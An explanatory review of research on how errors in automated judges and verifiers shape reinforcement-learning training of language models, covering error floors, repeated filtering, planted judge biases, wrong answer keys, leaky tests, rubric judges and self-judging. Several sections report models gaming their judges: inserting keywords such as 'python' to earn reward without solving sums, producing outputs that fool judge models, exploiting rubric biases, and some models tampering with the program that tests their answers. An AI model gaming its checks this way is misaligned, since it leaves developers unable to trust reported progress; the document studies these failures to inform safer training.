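Some judge errors are tied to the question rather than the answer. If the answer key is wrong, the judge rejects the correct answer every time and accepts only the answer in the key. In the statistics of label noise, this is example-dependent noise. The same formula applies, since the model learns the wrong answer if it ever gives the one in the key, and otherwise the question provides no training signal. If each question could be treated separately, the floor would be at most the share of questions with a wrong key. That share can be large, as *Checking the Checkers* reports annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that involve writing database queries. The survey concludes that errors tied to particular inputs either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage. But the formula doesn't account for the fact that a real model uses the same parameters for every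 question, so what it learns from one wrong key can affect its other answers.

### Convergence on the judge's own beliefs

Research on model collapse, the decline in quality when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, has produced a similar result for numerical estimates. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* considers a model that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation. The true coefficients are θ*, but the judge's estimate of them is centred on θ_c. In each round, the model generates data points and the judge accepts those close enough to the values calculated from θ_c. If the number of accepted points keeps growing from round to round, the model's estimate converges on θ_c, so the error floor is the squared distance between θ_c and θ*.

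The early rounds can still help, because a model that started with little data has a noisy estimate and filtering reduces the noise. Once the noise is gone, only the judge's bias remains. If the starting estimate was already closer to the truth than θ_c is, long training makes the estimate worse. A stricter judge, which accepts only points very close to its own predictions, brings the model to θ_c faster, as a 60-round simulation confirmed, but does not change the end point.

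The paper's experiments with larger models support this less directly. An image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds and then levelled off. With weaker judges, it levelled off earlier or got worse. But the researchers attribute part of the plateau to the small starting set, which limited the variety of digits the generator could draw. In their text experiment, they selected summaries by comparing them with the true reference summaries, so it does not test a biased judge.

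Other papers vary who filters the data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues to curators with different preferences, and reaches the same limit when those preferences are identical. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies malicious curation and finds that the loop is vulnerable when the selected data correlate negatively with what users want, much as a negative J reverses learning under GRPO.

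Ferbach and colleagues also analyse mixing real data into every round. The model then stays within a bounded distance of the real data instead of ending up with only the highest-scoring answers. In a calculation for the judge in the bottom row of the table, if 5% of each round's training answers to a question are known to be correct, the error rate settles at 50% instead of 100%. At 10% or more, it goes to zero, because the added answers make up for the correct ones that the judge rejects. These results are optimistic because they assume that the developers already know the answers to the questions they are training on.

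### Replacing rejected answers with correct ones

If developers have a source of correct answers, they can replace rejected answers instead of discarding them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) analyses a cheap model whose rejected answers go to a more capable teacher model. The cheap model then trains on the teacher's replacements but not on the answers that the judge accepted.

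In the running example, training can correct the thirty wrong answers that the judge rejects, but the ten it accepts remain, so the floor is qβ, or 10%. Filtering left an error rate of 15.6% after one round because it kept the same ten errors while shrinking the total from 100 answers to 64. With replacement, the errors in the blind spot also do not multiply, because the loop never trains on them.

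The floor can be lower if learning from corrected errors also fixes some of the errors that the judge missed. Rajput and colleagues divide the error rate into d = q(1 − β), the errors that the judge rejects, and b = qβ, the errors that it accepts. From one round to the next,

d_new = (1 − c) × d

b_new = b − γ × (d − d_new)

Here c is the share of rejected errors that one round corrects, and γ is the carry-over, the reduction in accepted errors for each unit of reduction in rejected ones. Over the whole of training, d falls from its starting value d₀ to zero, so

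floor = q₀β₀ − γd₀

where q₀ and β₀ are the starting error rate and miss rate. With q₀β₀ = 0.10, d₀ = 0.30 and a carry-over of 0.1, the floor is 7%. If each round corrects half of the rejected errors, q goes from 40% to 23.5%, 15.3% and 11.1% on the way there. A carry-over of one third would remove the floor altogether.

The model assumes that the blind spot never changes, that the mix of questions stays the same, that c and γ are constant, and that the teacher's own errors vanish. The researchers consider the fixed blind spot the least realistic assumption. If the teacher is the same model as the judge, some of its replacements may be wrong in ways that the judge would accept. If the developers also train on accepted answers, b gains an extra αb in every round, where α measures how strongly training reinforces the missed errors. This can push the error above qβ, but b then grows without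 limit in the equation, so the equation can describe only a limited number of rounds.

Rajput and colleagues never got a real training loop to improve the cheap model, so they tested the equations in a simulation. A small classifier sorted inputs into ten classes, and the judge approved every answer in one region of the input space. Users saw the teacher's answer whenever the judge rejected the classifier's, so the error rate for users was b. That rate fell from 33.4% to 24.9% over eight rounds, averaged over 20 runs, and would have reached zero with a perfect judge. The researchers concede that some floor was almost inevitable, because the simulation kept every accepted answer out of the training data.

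The size of the carry-over is more informative but harder to interpret. Rajput and colleagues put it at 0.83, assuming that training removed every rejected error. But the classifier's own error rate was still 30.4% at the end, including 5.5 points of errors that the judge could detect. Allowing for these, the carry-over is about 1.8, so missed errors fell by more than detected ones. With a perfect judge and the same training rule, the classifier's own error rate was 28.3%, only about two points lower, so most of the remaining error was due to the classifier's limited ability, not the judge. Corrections elsewhere may reduce a language model's blind spot much less, and no experiment has measured γ for a language model.

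### Asking the same judge again

Developers can also have the judge read each answer several times and take the majority verdict. With enough readings, the majority accepts every answer whose a is above one half and rejects every answer whose a is below it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives when this helps a system that picks one of the accepted answers without changing the model. Repeated reading lowers the accuracy of accepted answers if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

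In Iyengar's example, 40% of a model's answers are correct. The judge accepts 90% of these on every reading and the rest on none. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and the judge accepts these 75% of the time and the others 5% of the time. With one reading, s is 0.90, β is 0.47, and the accuracy among accepted answers is 0.561. A majority vote over many readings accepts all the convincing wrong answers and rejects the others, so β rises to 0.60 while s stays at 0.90, and accuracy falls to 0.500. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of readings, many readings raise s from 0.60 to 1. Accuracy then rises from 0.460 to 0.526, even though β again rises from 0.47 to 0.60.

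The rule for combining the readings matters as much as their number. In the original example, keeping only answers that the judge accepts in all three readings raises accuracy from 0.561 to 0.703, because correct answers that pass once always pass again. In the variation, the same rule lowers accuracy from 0.460 to 0.363. Each round of retraining works like one more reading under this rule.

Majority voting should not change where repeated filtering ends, because the probability that a majority accepts an answer increases with a, so the most accepted answer stays the same. But voting can considerably change how fast filtering gets there. With many readings, a majority accepts an answer with a = 0.75 almost as reliably as one with a = 1, so training can barely separate the two.

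Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500. On MATH-500, replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, it added 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers per question and 4.8 points with 64. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

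### Floors that a better judge would not remove

An error rate can stop falling because the model never produces the correct answer, even if the judge has no blind spot. In that case, neither filtered retraining nor GRPO can help. A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a correct answer can be too unlikely to appear in a small number of attempts. If its probability is 0.1%, it appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. In the data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of 128 competition problems. With thousands of attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct answer to 98% of them, so the obstacle for most of these problems was the number of attempts.

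A judge's blind spot does more harm on questions where none of the model's attempts are correct. A perfect judge would reject every attempt, so these questions would add nothing to the training data, but a judge that accepts some errors can add only wrong answers from them.

A limited budget or a penalty for leaving the starting model can also stop the error rate from falling. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in their model, t rounds of filtering give the same result as fully optimising the score r with a penalty of weight 1/t, so stopping early leaves errors in the same way as a strong penalty does. Details of the training procedure can add to the remaining errors. In one set of experiments covered by *Checking the Checkers*, with a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, random errors lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The researchers had removed the usual cap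 on the size of each update, and in a short test, restoring it raised the result with noisy verdicts by about 6 points.

Longer training lowers the error rate if the training budget was the obstacle, a weaker penalty lowers it if the penalty was the obstacle, and more attempts per question help if the model was not producing correct answers. None of these removes a blind spot in the judge. With the judge in the bottom row of the table, the error rate is lowest after one round, so longer training is harmful. A penalty that keeps the model close to where it was after that round does less damage than training without a penalty.

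## What happened in experiments where the judge's errors followed a pattern?

In experiments, judges whose errors followed a pattern have caused anything from a short delay to an almost total loss of the skill the researchers were training. The judge's miss rate before training did not predict the outcome well. The outcome depended more on whether the model could learn one habit that made the judge accept its answers to every question, and whether that habit kept the model from answering correctly.

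### Planted errors in an arithmetic judge

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* provides the cleanest evidence because it deliberately added errors to a perfect judge. It trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table gives the average share of 500 further questions that each trained model solved on a single attempt.

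| Judge's errors during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
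| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers distinguish four outcomes:

- Ideal: the judge makes almost no errors and the model learns normally.
- Delayed: accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: accuracy rises and then stops at a clearly lower level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, in the worst cases to almost nothing.

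With a judge that rejected half of the correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. They count random errors as a delay, which seems to understate the effect in this case.

Patterned rejections also mostly caused delays, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the judge rejects. In an extreme test, the judge rejected every correct answer written in English, so its recognition rate s started near zero. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that misled the judge's language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

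The plateaus came from wrong acceptances. With the judge that accepted near misses, β rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer in a group got the same score, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. The right answers were within the models' reach. Before training, Qwen answered 86% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, and OLMo 76%. Some of the improvement before the plateau may have little to do with arithmetic, because untrained Qwen already solves 53% of the questions when it samples answers with less randomness.

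After training with the "python" judge, Qwen solved only 4% of the questions even with 16 attempts at each, so the collapse changed more than the answer the model gave most often.

### Why two keywords led to different outcomes

Both models changed their answers beyond adding the keyword, and both kinds of answer satisfied the judge. When the keyword was "Certainly", the answers opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program instead of doing the arithmetic, then gave an arbitrary number as the program's output.

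The idealised calculation for repeated filtering does not predict this collapse. Correct answers and answers with the keyword have the same acceptance rate, a = 1, so filtering would leave the ratio between them unchanged. A likely reason for the difference is that the calculation treats each question separately, whereas a keyword that earns a reward on one sum earns one on every sum.

To predict which habits do harm, the researchers measured how often a phrase appeared before training and how strongly it was associated with correct answers. They call the second quantity the conditional advantage:

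C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain phrase t

The true advantage is the GRPO advantage an answer would get from a perfect judge. In a group of four answers with one correct, the correct answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. C is about +0.58 for a phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears in two wrong answers.

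The researchers then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a judge that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. They chose each phrase from those that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of these runs show the main results.

| Answers with the phrase before training | C | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions without answering |
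| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition while working correctly |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the sums without the phrase |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase as part of correct working |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse. A rare one disappeared, because correct answers also earned rewards and seldom contained it. Phrases associated with correct answers, whether common or rare, spread with them until the judge accepted almost everything and accuracy stalled. A judge's error associated with correct answers can therefore leave the model less accurate than a rare error associated with wrong ones.

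The four runs in the table don't fit the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, which says that the loss of accuracy follows the product of C and the initial frequency. Ordered from the most negative product to the most positive, the runs have final accuracies of 2%, 89%, 72% and 68%. The two quantities do help to predict the outcome, but not when combined into a single number.

The effect of a judge's errors also depended on the starting model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in training, so the judge that had ruined the other two models did it no harm. A judge that accepted near misses had only stalled the other models, but it made this one collapse unless the margin it allowed was tiny. The researchers suspect that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewards for getting close did not push it to improve.

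When the "python" judge accepted the keyword only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. When the judge accepted it 50% of the time, neither model exploited the keyword and training was close to ideal.

### Near misses on one side

A judge that accepts a smaller set of wrong answers can train a worse model. The researchers took the judge that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and restricted it to one side. If the right answer is 80 and the margin is 10%, the original judge accepts anything from 72 to 88, and a one-sided judge accepts only 80 to 88. The one-sided judge misses fewer errors, so before training its β is lower and its J is higher. Yet it produced a worse model, especially with OLMo.

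The likely explanation is that the middle of the accepted range moves from 80, the correct answer, to 84. Training a model to answer near the middle therefore still leads it to the correct answer when the judge accepts errors on both sides, but leads it to overestimate when the judge accepts only errors that are too high. Developers who compared the two judges only by their error rates would pick the wrong one.

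### Occasional access to ground truth

The researchers also replaced the faulty judge with the perfect one at regular intervals. For the judges that had caused plateaus, doing this on one step in ten turned the plateau into something close to a delay. For the "python" judge, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and the researchers had to use the perfect judge on every second step to prevent it.

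In most of these runs, the model kept the habit that satisfied the faulty judge but combined it with correct working, and β still rose to 1. The faulty judge then accepted every answer, so it had no further influence and the model learned only from the steps with the perfect judge.

The main results held in three repetitions, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic problem and from error patterns much simpler than those of most real judges.

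### Wrong answer keys

Other patterned errors do not give the model a habit that works on every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using a judge with a faulty answer key. They replaced the correct answers in the key with wrong ones that the model itself had given. Earlier work had used the same set of wrong answers and reported little damage, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of these answers were in fact correct and removed those.

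On three sets of competition problems, a model trained with a key in which every answer was wrong scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained with the correct key. J is negative for such a key, so the model should have collapsed if the errors had been random. The average gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These losses look small partly because training had little to add. A model rewarded only for using the required answer format did at least as well as the one trained with the wholly wrong key. The model trained with the wrong key therefore got none of the benefit that correct answers would have added beyond the format. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. Average accuracy peaked around step 200 of 600 and then declined, so longer training might have made the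 final figures worse.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop in which the model earns rewards for mistakes it already tends to make. During training, it earned 149% more reward with the wrong key than with the correct one, and its answers became less varied. A key of random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, which did not match the model's own mistakes, did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Guessing a number in that range may have occasionally earned a reward on any question, but the experiment did not test this.

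Human mistakes in the answer keys also harmed training. Zhu and Kang corrected the keys for the sample of 600 database-query tasks in which 62% of the keys had errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected keys than on the originals. This result is more relevant to developers because the mistakes were real and the models were much larger.

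### Leaky tests whose errors did not grow

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two judges on 250 short Python tasks. One used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained five times with each judge, for 400 GRPO steps each time. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the most closely studied model, scored 8.4 points higher during training with the original tests than with the generated ones. Its accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 lower to 0.4 higher.

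The model also did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Of the programs that passed them, 14.5% failed the larger test set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% did in the last quarter. Only about half of these failing programs were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests in the larger set or time limits.

In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every program the weak tests accepted failed the larger test set, so all the positive advantage went to code that was wrong or at least suspect. Even so, the model did not settle on one mistake. On the task where the weak tests accepted the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake, so the weak tests seem to have let existing kinds of error through without introducing new ones.

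### What separates these cases from collapse

The most plausible difference is how many questions a rewarded mistake works on. Writing "python" satisfied the judge on every question. A wrong entry in an answer key rewards a mistake on only one question, and a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task will usually fail those for another. Training on such mistakes gives the model no general shortcut to learn, but it can still reinforce the poor reasoning behind them, which would explain the gradual losses in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

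The strength of training is another possible explanation that the experiments do not rule out. In the arithmetic study, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% with a perfect judge, so training clearly changed what the models did. In the study of leaky tests, accuracy on new tasks of the same kind rose by less than three points with either judge. Training that weak may not reveal much harm. A follow-up with 800 steps found no growth in two of the models, but for one of them the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The absence of growth is good evidence about small models on short tasks, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

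### Judges whose errors nobody planted

Most judges used in practice to check mathematics answers are programs that compare the final answer with a known one, and they err mainly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three such programs on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But on one hard set of problems, s, the share of correct answers accepted, fell to 0.78 because the programs often failed to recognise correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. The problem grew with more capable models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers.

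A language model can recognise more of those answers, and it was the more accurate judge on a fixed set of answers, but the rule-based judge worked better in training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the rule-based judge left the trained model somewhat less accurate than it could have been. With a judge model fine-tuned for the task, the scores kept rising, but the trained model's true accuracy diverged from them at around step 450 and then declined. The trained model had found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, which a test on ordinary answers would not have revealed.

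The survey describes the same failure with other judges. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu (2026), a judge model gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers to mathematics problems, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. In those runs, the trained models mostly stopped offering solutions and produced output that the judge accepted anyway, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs did not collapse, which suggests that whether a model finds such a weakness depends partly on chance, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

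Researchers knew about this kind of failure before they began training models on yes-or-no verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in 2022 for reward models, which learn to predict how much people will like an answer. With more optimisation, the true quality of the answers rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The survey cites their work as early evidence that training eventually over-optimises a learned score, and argues that more recent work has often overlooked this risk by treating the judge as exact.

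### Weak and strong judges with scoring rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a judge model decide which criteria an answer meets. *Checking the Checkers* reports several 2026 experiments with such judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical questions, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly denied credit for 6.8% of met criteria. On science questions, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

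These rates understate the problem during training. Of the medical criteria for which the trained model newly gained credit, the share that the weak judge credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, even though most of the judge's verdicts overall may still have been right.

There was no such trend with a strong judge, but using one did not guarantee better answers. When other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The trained model had apparently learned to meet the rubric's criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. Even a judge that applies the rubric more accurately cannot supply the missing criteria. This interpretation depends on whether the judges without the rubric were right, which is hard to establish for tasks of this kind.

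Liu and colleagues found that models exploited judges of every size when the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. With reasoning judges, the trained model's outputs also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure true quality. The model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, which researchers without an independent standard could easily have mistaken for success.

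Wang, Hao and colleagues ran an experiment more comparable to the arithmetic study, in which they planted eight biases in rubric judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task. As with the phrases in the arithmetic study, the outcome depended on whether the model came across the error while learning the task.

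### How far the results generalise

*Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies and concludes that the structure of a judge's errors determines how they affect training, with the error rate determining how large the loss is. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and other patterned errors do less damage than these. This reconciles findings that seem to contradict each other, such as Plesner and colleagues' finding that an imperfect judge is good enough and Zhu and Kang's that wrong answer keys are destructive.

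However, this conclusion is less useful for prediction than it sounds, because researchers often don't know that a model can trigger an error until it does. Developers who already know which pattern to look for can get some warning by measuring how common it is and how strongly it correlates with correct answers. The judge's overall accuracy gives a rougher warning. In one study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

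The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, few train models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most use mathematics problems. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

Qwen models can be unusual in ways that affect the results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Part of the reason may be that Qwen had already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Zhu and Kang's results are less affected by this, because their tests included competitions held after the model's release.

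Which model is more vulnerable depends on how the judge fails. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the judge flipped 30% of its verdicts at random, although J was still 0.4, whereas a Qwen model of similar size still learned well with 40% flipped. But when models could tamper with the program that tested their answers, Llama-3.1-8B rarely or never did so, even after training on examples that included tampering, while two Qwen models with the same preparation began tampering within 100 steps.

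## Does the judge miss more as the model gets stronger?

A fixed judge often misses a larger share of a stronger model's errors (a higher miss rate β), although the measurements are few and imperfect. The total number of missed errors need not rise with β, because a stronger model makes fewer errors, but the judge's verdicts help less with those that remain. Training against an imperfect judge can also raise β even when the model gets no better at the task.

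### One judge and models of six sizes

Rajput and colleagues measured β directly. They had one judge, GPT-4o mini, assess the answers that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters gave to GSM8K's school-level word problems. The judge saw the problem and the model's working but not the correct answer. A program established the ground truth by comparing final answers with the answer key. β rose from 0.12 for the smallest model (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17) to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter model (0.44 to 0.66). The values for the three largest models were too close to tell apart, so the rise seems to level off.

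Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to the kind of mistakes each model makes. A small model makes crude errors that are easy to spot, while a larger model's wrong working looks much like correct working. A judge too weak to notice subtle errors will therefore miss more of the larger model's mistakes, even if it doesn't share that model's weaknesses.

A stronger judge missed far fewer errors. On hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, answered by the 7-billion-parameter model, β fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o mini to about 0.05 with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because they study systems that send each rejected answer to an expensive model. For filtered retraining, missing fewer errors is worth the loss of some correct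 answers. With s = 0.85 and β = 0.05, one round of filtering would cut the error rate from 39% to about 4%. With GPT-4o mini, the error rate would still be at least 21%, even if that judge accepted every correct answer. However, GPT-4.1 could solve most of these problems itself, so the result is only weak evidence about judges that are weaker than the model.

The researchers, from a small company called AltSlate Labs, ran each setting once. The comparisons between models and between judges involved no training, so variation between training runs does not affect them.

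### Fewer errors, but harder ones to catch

Weaker models can leave more errors among accepted answers, as Stroebl and colleagues found, even if β rises with model strength. The table uses the lowest and highest β that Rajput and colleagues measured on GSM8K, along with assumed error rates and a recognition rate of s = 0.90 for both models.

| Per 100 answers | Weak model (q = 0.60, β = 0.12) | Strong model (q = 0.10, β = 0.55) |
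|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 52.8 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 36 | 81 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 16.7% | 6.4% |

The judge catches only 45% of the strong model's errors, compared with 88% of the weak model's, yet the strong model's accepted answers are more reliable. In this example, β rises mainly because the obvious errors, which the judge can catch, fall by more than 90%, while those it misses fall by about a quarter.

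The higher β lowers J from 0.78 to 0.35, which makes further training less effective. If the judge's errors are random, each round of idealised filtering multiplies the odds of an error by β/s, which is 0.13 for the weak model and 0.61 for the strong one. If β continued to rise as the model improved, progress would stop once β reached s and J fell to zero.

Rajput and colleagues' data fit this reconciliation less well than the assumed error rates do. Their confidence intervals imply that about 170 of the smallest model's 300 answers were wrong, compared with nearly 80 of the 14-billion-parameter model's. The judge would then have missed about 20 of the smallest model's errors and about 40 of the larger model's. With s = 0.90, about 17% of the larger model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with about 15% of the smallest model's.

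Larger models may really make more convincing errors in absolute terms. But an error rate of about a quarter is surprisingly high for a model of this size on school arithmetic, so the scoring program may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. Each time the judge rightly accepted such an answer, the researchers would have recorded a miss. These false misses would raise β most for strong models, because they make few real errors. So the rise in β is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

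Missed errors also distort any measure of progress that relies on the judge. Rajput and colleagues tried to improve the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by training it on a teacher's replacements for rejected answers, but the training made it worse. The error rate of the answers that users would receive stayed near 3% throughout when estimated with the judge, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the answer key. The judge had already accepted most of these answers, so it found few errors when it checked them again. These figures come from a single training run, and scoring mistakes may have affected them because training damaged the model's answer format.

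### The generation–verification gap

β and s describe the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure their combined effect with the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. For a single question, this is

gap = q − qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)s) = q(1 − q)J / A

where A is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. For the judge in the running example, the gap is 40% − 15.6%, or 24.4 points. It is 43.3 points for the weak model in the table above and 3.6 for the strong one.

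The gap cannot exceed q, so a model that makes few errors has a small gap even with an excellent judge. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, the gap divided by q, which is the share of the error rate that filtering removes. In the example, this share is 72% for the weak model and 36% for the strong one.

Song and colleagues paired Qwen-2 models of four sizes as answerers and judges to see how the gap depends on both models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every GSM8K test question. The judge reasoned about each answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the answers with high scores. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

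| Model that answers | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

The gap generally grows as the judge gets stronger and shrinks as the model gets stronger. Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable, since the 72-billion-parameter model has fewer errors to remove. But having fewer errors can't explain the negative values for the smallest judge, which mean that J was below zero on at least some questions. Training on that judge's verdicts would push the model towards wrong answers on those questions.

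The pattern was less consistent for Llama-2 models. When the 7-billion-parameter judge reasoned before scoring, it added about 0.3 points whether the answering model had 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. When the researchers instead used the probability the judge gave to the label "Correct", its contribution fell from 2.2 points to 0.8 and then to −0.1 as the answering model grew. The scoring method can therefore affect whether a judge's contribution shrinks as the answering model gets stronger.

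### Facts and puzzles

On factual questions, even a judge as strong as the model may barely improve accuracy. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models judge their own answers to Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The largest model answered 41% correctly, but filtering the answers by these judgments changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model size.

Davidson and colleagues found that newer models have a much larger advantage in checking answers over producing them. They asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. This gives s = 0.80, β = 0.12 and J = 0.68.

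The two results are compatible because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the altered scores, whereas Song and colleagues tested the models on their own mistakes. A model may reject an arbitrary false score and still accept the false score it would have given. Training depends on the β for errors the trained model makes, and tests with invented errors can understate it.

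In another of Davidson and colleagues' tests, on weekly song charts, leading models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A judge with this weakness would systematically accept near misses. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve their checking overall. It made OpenAI's models accept more true claims and more false ones, so s and β increased together.

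Davidson and colleagues taught their smaller models invented facts, then trained them further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to recall the invented facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them. A model can therefore remain a useful judge of facts it once learned but can no longer recall.

An answer that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular judge to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers. Most models gained nothing from filtering their own solutions, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 17 points, from an initial accuracy of 9%. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to apply even these simple rules, and that these models check arithmetic better because they saw more of it in training.

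### Models that judge themselves

When a model judges its own answers, the judge gets stronger along with the model. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the relative gap for self-judging grew with the computation used to pre-train the model, at least when the judge reasoned before scoring. The smallest models could not improve their answers by judging them. Larger models removed a larger share of their errors, so β need not rise relative to s if the judge improves fast enough.

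That comparison is between separate models, however, and gains from repeated self-training soon ran out. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters filter their own GSM8K answers and train on the ones they kept. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all sizes. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, which suggests they had settled on wrong answers to some questions. According to the formula, the gap is zero on any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the judge's J.

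Some of the improvement in accuracy came from the models learning to put their answers in the format that the scoring program expected, not from better arithmetic. This is why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved after one round by more than filtering alone could explain. This kind of scoring problem may have inflated β in Rajput and colleagues' measurements.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a simpler form of self-judging. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the researchers rewarded those that matched the most common final answer. This judge is perfect if the most common answer is correct. But if 40% of the answers agree on one wrong result, 30% are correct and the rest are scattered among other wrong results, the judge rejects every correct answer (s = 0) and accepts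 40 of every 70 wrong ones (β = 0.57). J is then −0.57, and training makes the model worse on that question.

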